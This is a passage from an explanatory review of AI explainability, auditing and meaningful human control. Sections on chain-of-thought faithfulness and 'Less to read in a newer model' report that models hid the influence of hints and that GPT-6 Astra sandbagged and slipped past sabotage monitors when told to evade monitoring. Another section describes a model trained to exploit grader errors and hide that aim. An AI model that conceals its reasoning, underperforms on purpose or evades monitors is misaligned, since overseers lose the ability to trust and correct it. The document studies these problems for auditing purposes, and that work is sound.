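Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources moved the two figures in opposite directions, which is what an aid to judgement should do. (People followed wrong answers more than right ones in the first column because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

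Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on the aim. People miss the fewest model errors when they see only the sources. But adding an explanation would lead to more correct answers overall if the model were right more than about 57% of the time, assuming the percentages in the table stayed the same for a more accurate model.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were all real and relevant, whereas a chatbot that cites invented or irrelevant pages could do harm by looking well supported.

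More people read the evidence when it is on the same screen as the AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. About two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the explanation in 52% and the verdict in 41%.

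Warren and colleagues compared a plain restatement of an AI's verdict with two kinds of written explanation, one explaining the verdict and the other explaining how certain the system was. Neither explanation had a detectable effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Across all groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This may be right, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of access because every group could open the evidence. The experiment was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a change of a few points like those in the other experiments. People with an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence (55% to 57%) than people without one (83%). *Enhancing Understanding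 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints this experiment as a chapter, so it is not independent confirmation.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of evidence. Participants checked AI-generated answers using either a full document, passages that a search tool had picked out of it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as people with the full document, and worked faster. People with the explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a score for how well a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that raising that score requires outside information suited to the subject, since more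 polished reasoning from the same model is apparently not enough.

### Contradictions that readers can see

Kim and colleagues also found that people followed 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half.

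This comparison was preregistered, but the contradictions arose by chance in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Most people also accepted the answer even when the explanation undermined it. Kim and colleagues suggest software that detects and highlights contradictions, but did not test it.

How people think of language models may affect whether they rely on answers that contradict themselves. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed some participants a short video that presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. In a follow-up study with 604 people, the video made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

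Showing people a conflict without explaining what it means may do little to help them reject wrong advice. In the used-car experiment, people who could see that the photograph and specification verdicts disagreed overrode wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 46% for people who couldn't see it. But when the verdicts agreed, displaying them reduced the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. People apparently treated agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users how much a conflict lowers the chance that the advice is right.

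### Uncertainty that reflects the model's accuracy

Readers respond to stated uncertainty. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose as its opening changed from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, they kept only the responses in which the two matched. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The analysis is a simulation, but it uses real people's judgements, and the result held for all three models.

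People's readiness to respond to uncertainty statements also makes badly chosen ones risky. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 63% of the AI's verdicts when it displayed high certainty and 47% when it displayed low certainty. Warren and colleagues had chosen claims for which certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right, so the number influenced people without helping them. Written explanations of the uncertainty did not make people more selective, and some participants found them confusing.

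Uncertainty cues can also make people more cautious in general. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which marking uncertain words, or withholding a direct answer, reduced overreliance. These measures often slowed users down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance, though a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective.

In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording of a model's explanations to its confidence helped participants judge when to doubt it, but did not make their own answers more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. To benefit from a warning, they would have needed other help, such as a source or an expert.

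## Whether explanations make a system auditable

Someone reading an AI's reasons for a single answer has to decide whether to accept that answer. Auditors have to find out whether claims about the whole system are true, for example that it treats men and women alike, or that the reasons it gives are the ones that drove its decisions. *Auditability* is the property of a system that lets a qualified examiner test such claims and reconstruct past decisions. The examiner needs:

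- access to the system, ranging from permission to submit test cases to possession of the code, parameters and training data;
- records of what went into each decision, what came out and what people did next;
- a standard to test against, such as a maximum error rate;
- enough independence to report an unwelcome result.

Explanations can add to the records and help an examiner use their access, but they can't supply a standard or protect the examiner from pressure.

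Auditing a model can depend heavily on access to its data and code, as a fraud-detection model in Rotterdam shows. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the model's history from public documents. The city used the model to choose welfare recipients for re-examination, and in 2019 it prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations. Rotterdam's Court of Audit criticised the arrangements in 2021, and the city withdrew the model that year. In 2023, journalists coordinated by Lighthouse Reports showed that the model had performed poorly and had picked out people from vulnerable groups much more often than expected. They were able to show this because Rotterdam gave them the training data, the model file and the code. None of the dozens of other cities they contacted would share its code.

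The journalists found the bias by running the model, not by reading explanations of its decisions. Rotterdam could have found it earlier. The developers had built tools to measure disparities between groups, but the people operating the model never actively used them.

### One refusal and a thousand applications

A hypothetical bank receives 500 applications from each of two groups. It approves 300 from group A (60%) and 180 from group B (36%), so the ratio of the approval rates is 0.6. As a rule of thumb in hiring, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and an auditor who borrowed that standard would investigate. The gap between the rates is more than seven times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

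The bank's model doesn't receive the applicant's group. It approves everyone who has low debt and lives outside a list of postcodes.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Low debt | 375 | 375 |
| Low debt and outside the listed postcodes (approved) | 300 | 180 |
| Refused | 200 | 320 |

Every refusal letter truthfully cites debt, postcode or both. An auditor could read all 520 letters, find no false statements, and still not know that the bank approves the two groups at different rates, because the letters don't state the applicant's group and only cover people who were refused. The auditor would have to compare decisions across applicants to find the disparity.

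Once the auditor has found the gap, the explanations help by pointing to debt and postcode as the things to check. Equal numbers in each group have low debt, so debt can't be causing the gap, and without the postcode rule the bank would have approved 375 people from each group. To judge whether the rule is justified, the auditor would need evidence on whether people in those postcodes repay their loans, but the bank has none because it refused them all.

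The auditor also has to choose the right test. If she resubmitted each application with only the applicant's group changed, the model would pass, because group isn't one of its inputs and its decisions wouldn't change. It would still fail the comparison of approval rates. To compare those rates, she needs to know each applicant's group, which many lenders don't record.

A rule with two conditions is easy to read, but Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs. Buszydlik and colleagues calculate that these form 49,455 pairs, and a description such as "single mother" combines about five inputs. They also listed five ways the whole arrangement could have gone wrong, and judged that explanations could have mitigated two of them if they were faithful and easy to understand. Explanations could have helped staff interpret the model's output and helped recipients complain. They could not have repaired poor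 data, made the city tell people that a model had selected them, or stopped it from investigating the same people repeatedly. This is an analysis of one system on paper and does not count harms that occurred.

### Flaws that explanations exposed

Explanations have a better record at revealing what a model has learned. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses. Heat maps showed that it often relied on a line of text, a source tag that a photographer had added to many of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. They also wrote software that groups large numbers of heat maps so that an analyst can look for odd strategies across a whole dataset.

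Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found something similar in a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network responded partly to metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image, which differ between hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one hospital than in those from another, so identifying the hospital helped the network predict pneumonia. It did worse on X-rays from a hospital whose images were not in its training data.

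The best-known case is the pneumonia model that assigned a lower risk to asthma patients, a flaw that researchers found through readable models. In the mid-1990s, they compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. According to Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, a program that learns explicit rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the researchers couldn't read what the networks had learned and decided they were not safe to use on patients.

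Researchers at Microsoft and Cornell later returned to the same data with a generalized additive model, which calculates a separate contribution for each fact about the patient and adds them up. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, reports that it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. The researchers could easily see the asthma pattern in it, and they also found a pattern for patients with a history of chest pain. Anyone can inspect each contribution in such a model separately, including those they had no reason to suspect. But the model does not show which contributions are dangerous. It took medical knowledge to recognise that the asthma pattern came from the care those patients had received.

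### Checking the explanation itself

We can't tell from these successes how often explanations miss a flaw, because flaws that people overlook don't get reported. To find out, researchers need models whose flaws they already know, or tests that a faithful explanation would have to pass.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map after each step. Randomising the parameters destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly did, even when the upper layers were random.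 These maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without a trained model.

A map can pass these tests by responding to the parameters and still be wrong about which pixels matter. Failing them may also be weaker evidence against a method than it appears. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the results came from the choice of tasks rather than from the methods. For instance, maps of two very different networks may both highlight the one obvious object in a photograph.

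In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied the problem that matters most to an auditor, finding a flaw nobody has thought of. They trained image models on data in which an irrelevant cue, such as a visible tag or a slight blur in the background, gave away the answer. They then applied three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, methods that retrieve influential training examples, and methods that test whether a model uses a named concept.

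The methods were ineffective when the examiner did not already know the cue, especially when it was hard to see, like the blur. An examiner who suspects the tag can check whether the map highlights it. But to an examiner who does not suspect blur, a map of a blurred background looks like a map of any other background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms by pointing to a cue in models that did not depend on it. The source tag and the hospital markers were easier flaws to find because they were small, visible, and obviously irrelevant once someone noticed them.

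Auditors can also run several explanation methods on the same case, but these often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that practitioners mostly settled such disagreements with rules of thumb, such as favouring a method they knew. LIME can also give different explanations for the same case each time it runs, because it works from random samples. Pathak (2026) points out in *TRACE* that a compliance officer can hardly defend a reason for refusing a loan if it changes when the software runs again.

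Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model adds one point of risk for every £1,000 of debt and two for every missed payment. An applicant owes £30,000 and has missed six payments. The average applicant owes £22,000 and has missed one, while the average approved applicant owes £12,000 and has missed none.

| Compared with | Points from debt | Points from missed payments |
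| --- | --- | --- |
| The average applicant | 8 | 10 |
| The average approved applicant | 18 | 12 |

Both rows show correct Shapley shares, but the main reason for the high risk is missed payments in one and debt in the other. An auditor who receives only one row has to know which comparison the bank chose. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can make the same mistake. Pathak nevertheless counts agreement between SHAP and LIME towards a score for how well a company can explain its decisions. Developers can also build a model so that standard explanation methods make it look harmless.

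### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (published in 2024), proved that for some questions a large family of attribution methods can be no better than guessing. Their results rest on these assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output.
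- It is *linear*, meaning roughly that if a model is the sum of two simpler ones, its attributions are the sum of theirs.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, in which behaviour near one case says little about behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily qualify.
- The examiner has only the attributions to go on, and the method has to work for every model in the class.

SHAP meets the first two conditions, and so does integrated gradients, another widely used method.

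The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single input. If a bank predicts default from income alone, gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a 50% risk, and has an average prediction of 20%, completeness requires the method to assign the whole 30-point gap to income. One possible model predicts 55% at £29,000 and 45% at £31,000, so a small raise would help the applicant. Another swaps those two predictions, so the same raise would hurt her. Both models can easily be made to average 20% over all applicants by adjusting their predictions at other incomes. The attribution is then 30 points in each case, so nobody can tell from it which model the bank is using.

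Linearity carries the argument over to models with many inputs, and the theorem expresses the result in terms of errors. Suppose the examiner uses attributions to decide whether a model has some local property, such as a risk that falls as income rises. *Sensitivity* is how often she is right when the property is present, and *specificity* is how often she is right when it is absent. In the worst case

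sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin toss already achieves 1. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to finding spurious features and to advising people how to change a decision, which are two of the things auditors and applicants most want from an explanation.

The theorem describes only the worst case. It doesn't imply that SHAP misleads on any particular credit model, and a bank that uses only simple, smooth models has ruled out most of the troublesome ones. It also doesn't cover methods that lack the two properties, such as plain gradient maps. But it does rule out inferring a model's behaviour from attributions without knowing more about the model. In the income example, the auditor can easily learn more by checking the model's predictions at £29,000 and £31,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach in general, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and then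 query the model repeatedly.

### Whether a language model's reasoning reflects its answer

Many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If this passage recorded what drove the answer, it would be very useful to an auditor. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test in which researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model already gave its final answer early on, the rest of the reasoning had probably not influenced it.

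In a more recent test, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these, depending on the model. Among the kinds of hint, the acknowledgement rate was lowest for consistency hints, at 35.5%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

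Young's exact figures deserve some caution because he relied mostly on other language models to judge what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, he found that three ways of classifying them gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But no reasonable reclassification would bring the worst models close to full disclosure. A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an auditor who receives only the final answers loses most of the evidence. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but the final answers may omit it because they are short and leave most things out.

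Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the problem in ordinary questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions in which exactly one answer should be yes. In one pair, the questions were whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually said no to both. In one response it compared hemispheres, and in another it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, so each argument is plausible only when read without the other.

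Using strict criteria, Arcuschin and colleagues counted 13.5% of question pairs as unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, the worst of the 15 models, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model had done badly on tests with planted hints, so a low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. The contradictions may also have a cause other than unfaithful reasoning, since rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. The team found some evidence against this explanation, including signs inside the models of a bias towards yes or no before the reasoning began, but calls that evidence preliminary.

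The variation makes more sense if faithfulness depends on whether the model needs the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't solve the task without it, and others in which models kept writing long after reaching an answer. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down. An auditor can therefore put more weight on the written steps of a hard calculation than on the stated reasons for a quick judgement, such as whether to interview a job applicant.

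### Less to read in a newer model

Developers also use software to scan the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that this has become harder. Astra had more control over the contents of its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and says that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

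OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which nobody told the model to hide anything. A second model, the monitor, read Astra's chain of thought and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The score is, in essence,

(share of real cases detected) × (share of clean cases cleared)

so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Astra's chains of thought gave lower scores than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference arose because they were shorter, sometimes empty, and often left out the evidence that the monitor needed. In a test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of it. That is the same problem as a refusal letter with a respectable reason in it, except that here the reason may not have decided the case.

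Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers, however, did better than they had with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often cited the influence. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product and no outside examiner has reproduced them, though the company had little incentive to exaggerate results that reflect badly on the model. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

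### Auditing a model without taking its word

One way is to run the comparison across applicants on the language model itself. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their software works in steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect a decision, such as gender or the formality of the writing.
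2. It writes two versions of many applications, which differ only in that factor.
3. The model under audit decides on both versions, giving its reasoning.
4. A statistical test checks whether the decision flips more often in one direction than in the other.
5. Another model checks whether the reasoning cited the factor when the decision flipped. If it did so in no more than 30% of the responses, the software reports a hidden influence.

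Adding one sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications changed how often Claude Sonnet 4 approved them. Applicants from minority religions gained 3.7 percentage points in approval rate over 2,500 applications, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair of responses, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one version of the applicant and as acceptable for the other. All seven models tested had hidden influences of this kind. The gender influences favoured women and the race influences favoured minorities, typically by a few points.

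To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret biases. The software found 85% of them and flagged none of the biases that the model openly stated. However, it can only test factors that the first model suggests, and changing a name or a sentence may change more than the intended factor. The software also can't determine whether an influence is unfair, which depends on the auditor's standard.

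This sort of audit requires only permission to submit thousands of cases, not access to the model's internals, but the cases have to be realistic. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that simple instructions to avoid bias, which earlier studies had found effective, stopped working when the prompts included details such as a company's name and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by race or gender by up to 12%, a bias that an audit without those details would have missed.

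Deeper access helps when auditors don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated graders that developers use in training, including by exploiting the graders' known errors, and not to admit this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the aim, using a mix of searches through the data, analysis of the model's internal activity, and unusual prompts. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the aim.

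Only one team had restricted access, so the exercise can't separate the effect of access from the team's skill. It was also a favourable case, because the training data contained documents about the errors the model exploited. Still, the team that failed was the one that relied entirely on what the model wrote, and most outside examiners of commercial models have the same access.

### What a decision record has to contain

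Tests like these measure how a system behaves in general, but an auditor who wants to know what happened in a particular case needs records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out what a log must contain for someone to establish a yes-or-no fact from it later. A record *E* can settle a question *D* only if some procedure *f* exists for which *f(E)* gives the true answer to *D* in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two histories with different answers to *D* would leave the same log.

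Suppose a bank's log reads "14:02, refusal confirmed by reviewer 7". It would read the same whether the reviewer had the authority to approve the loan and ten minutes to think, or had neither. The log therefore can't show whether a person was able to intervene. Janssen argues that a record must identify what kind of thing each event was, in the terms of the question, and how the events relate to one another. He applies this to software agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions:

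| Question | What a bare log shows | What it also needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did protected data leave the organisation? | That the agent sent something | What kind of data it was, and whether the recipient was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | That the agent acted | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did confidential information reach the trading desk? | That one agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
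| Was the agent entitled to act? | That it used a permission | Who granted the permission, for what, and whether it was still valid |

Protecting a log against tampering proves that nobody altered it, but not that it contains the answer. A complete log can also be false if someone mislabels the events. Janssen claims only that these elements are necessary. His argument is logically sound, but whether audits fail in practice because elements are missing is an empirical question. He has planned an experiment with three panels of experts but has not yet reported results.

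A usable record of the refused loan with a predicted risk of 50% would contain the applicant's data as they stood that day, the model version, the prediction, and the 40% limit then in force. It should also contain the explanation the loan officer saw, because an explanation recomputed later may differ. If the bank's officers noted their own views before seeing the predictions, auditors could also calculate how often officers catch the model's errors. Without the rest of the record, nobody could tell whether the explanation played any part in the decision.

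Janssen leaves fairness out of his criterion because it is a property of many decisions taken together. To audit fairness, the bank would have to keep the records of approved applicants as well as refused ones.

### After the event

Comparing applicants also takes time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 60% and 36% at the usual level of statistical significance, an auditor needs about 67 applicants from each group. By then, the bank will have refused about 43 people from group B. If the rates were 60% and 55%, she would need about 1,500 from each group. Smaller disparities therefore last longer before anyone can be confident they exist.

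A bank can prevent some bad decisions by testing a model on past applications before using it. Only an audit at this stage can prevent the first bad decision. An audit of decisions already made can lead the bank to change the model, reopen cases or pay compensation, but by then a refusal may already have lost someone a house. Such an audit affects later decisions only if someone with the power to act on its findings does so, since auditors normally report on a system and don't run it. The journalists' analysis of Rotterdam's model was thorough, but it came out two years after the city had stopped using the model. By then, welfare recipients had already been investigated, some more than once.

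## What counts as meaningful human control

To prevent an unfair refusal rather than discover it in an audit, someone must control the system while it runs, or the terms on which it runs. Most organisations can name a person somewhere in the process. The debate about *meaningful human control* is about what else must be true for that person to have control.

### From weapons to loans

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 the idea was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics' main objections to these weapons were that robots could not make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as telling soldiers from civilians, that it was wrong in principle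 to let a machine decide who dies, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible if a weapon killed civilians by mistake. This last problem is known as a *responsibility gap*.

Many governments and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control without agreeing on what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes one view that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures was enough, and another that a person had to decide on each attack shortly before it began. Almost everyone agreed that a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on is not in control.

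The phrase has since spread well beyond weapons, as Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. Researchers now apply it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Refusing a loan is far less serious than killing someone, but in both cases the person who nominally made the decision may have had no real influence on it.

### Tracking and tracing

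Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to, so her decision process does not respond to that reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and has to answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the decision process of the people who design and use it. They derive two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

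The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. It must be true that the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. A good record is not enough, because the wolf and husky classifier could have one and still misclassify a husky in the snow. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) compares tracking to the way a thermometer's mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

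Suppose the loan applicant with a predicted risk of 50% has a short job history because she has just finished training as a nurse. The bank's policy is to disregard a short history in such cases. But the model receives only her debt and job history, so it would give the same 50% to someone with the same figures who had been dismissed for theft. The model therefore does not track a difference that the bank considers important, although it does track how much risk the bank will accept, because she would get the loan if the bank raised its limit from 40% to 55%. A loan officer who noticed the nursing course and could approve the loan would restore tracking, since the tracking condition applies to the model and the people around it together.

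The definition requires only that the reasons be human ones. They may belong to designers or lawmakers instead of the operator, so a system that stops an officer from refusing people out of spite can still be under human control. A system can also be under human control and serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and regard control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient. Applying the definition still requires a moral judgement about which reasons are relevant, so people who agree on the definition can disagree about whether a particular bank satisfies it.

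According to Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Veluwenkamp argues that to be under meaningful human control, a system must track reasons that really count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. On this view, a bank that cares only about profit does not gain meaningful control of its model merely because the model responds to profit. But Veluwenkamp also sees a difficulty, which is that if fairness is a reason for everyone, we cannot tell whose control a system is under just from knowing that it tracks fairness.

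The second condition, *tracing*, connects the system to particular people. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. For a machine, tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses it properly understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

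The bank may know who was involved in the refusal and still fail this condition. The developer understands the model, but thought the bank would use it only to pick applications for closer review. The manager who set the 40% limit knows that it leads to refusals, but not that the model ignores the reasons for a short job history. The officer who confirmed the refusal knows neither. The bank would meet the condition if the manager learned what the model leaves out and accepted that she had to answer for the resulting refusals.

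A system can meet the tracing condition but not the tracking condition, as when the manager knows about the model's blind spot and uses the model anyway. She may deserve blame, but the system is still not under meaningful control. A system can also meet only the tracking condition, if it happens to respond to all the right reasons but nobody at the bank understands it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people have a duty to check a system before they depend on it. A pilot should find out before take-off whether the collision-avoidance system will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency, and its designers should make it possible for her to check. Likewise, the loan officer should learn before her first case whether she can approve an applicant the model has rejected.

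### Four properties for designers

Engineers cannot build a system from two philosophical conditions alone, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that are more practical. They illustrate these properties with self-driving cars and a hiring system that scores video interviews. The last column of the table applies them to the bank.

| Property | What it requires | Example at the bank |
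| --- | --- | --- |
| A moral operating domain | Explicit limits on where the system can work and where it ought to, which it stays within | The bank uses the model only for applicants whose circumstances its two inputs describe fairly |
| Compatible representations | People and the AI have matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The officer knows that 50% is a risk of default, and that the model knows nothing about training courses |
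| Ability and authority | People can act on the responsibility they carry | The officer has the time, the documents and the permission to reverse a refusal |
| Linked actions | People know they are responsible when they make a decision, and anyone can trace an outcome back to those decisions | The record shows who chose the model and who set the limit |

The third property includes a rule of proportion, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues:

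ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority they can't use, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. A bank officer who may reverse any of a model's refusals but has only 20 seconds per case can't fully use that authority. If the bank then blames her for the model's mistakes, she is a scapegoat. A hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off on the AI's recommendations is in the same position.

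These properties came from structured brainstorming among engineers, designers and philosophers, so they are proposals rather than findings. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the moral limits in the first property will always be blurred, because people disagree about them and cannot quantify them. The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires explicit records. Researchers have also begun looking for ways to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, combines drivers' own sense of control with measurements of their behaviour.

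### Gates and switches

People use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" inconsistently. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by what happens if the person does nothing. A *human in the loop* must act before the process can produce a decision, while a *human on the loop* can stop or change decisions that the process produces by default.

Suppose the bank sends a refusal only after the loan officer confirms it. If she is ill for a week, nobody receives a refusal. If the bank instead sends every refusal after 24 hours unless she stops it, they all go out during the same absence. She may have the same screen and training in both cases.

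A mandatory sign-off is always a gate, however routine it becomes. An officer who confirms 300 refusals an hour is in the loop even if she reads none of them. Baum and Laux conclude that being in the loop does not make someone an overseer, which they define as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. An alert person at a switch may therefore protect applicants better than an inattentive one at a gate.

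Baum and Laux hold that oversight always comes from outside the decision process. On this view, an officer who reads each file carefully before signing has two roles, since she is part of the process when she signs and oversees it when she checks. One look at the file may serve both purposes, but the roles can conflict because her job in the process is to keep applications moving, which gives her a reason not to look for errors. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many cases, or software that shows when the officer's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

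An overseer can also lose independence by learning to think as the system does. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have shaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override it, but she may overlook the same patients it does.

Oversight also varies in its timing:

- *Immediate* oversight can change a decision before it takes effect.
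- *Delayed* oversight reviews past decisions and changes how the system handles later ones.
- *Advance* oversight sets the limits within which the system will act.

(Baum and Laux call these synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory.) Oversight is immediate rather than delayed if it happens before the decision takes effect, however much time has passed. If the bank holds all its refusals for a weekly review before sending them, the review is still immediate.

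Emergency braking shows why the third kind matters. A self-driving car brakes too quickly for anyone to step in, so the driver has no immediate oversight of the braking. But someone who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity, or the distance at which they engage, has control set in advance. That person must be able to revisit the settings after seeing how the car behaves, since otherwise the choice is just part of the design. The same driver might also have to confirm each lane change, which makes her a gate, and be able to override the car's choice of route, which makes her a switch. Whether a person is in or on the loop therefore depends on which decision is in question.

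### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions that an effective overseer has to meet. For the loan officer, they would mean roughly the following:

- *Causal power*: she can change a refusal, and the change takes effect.
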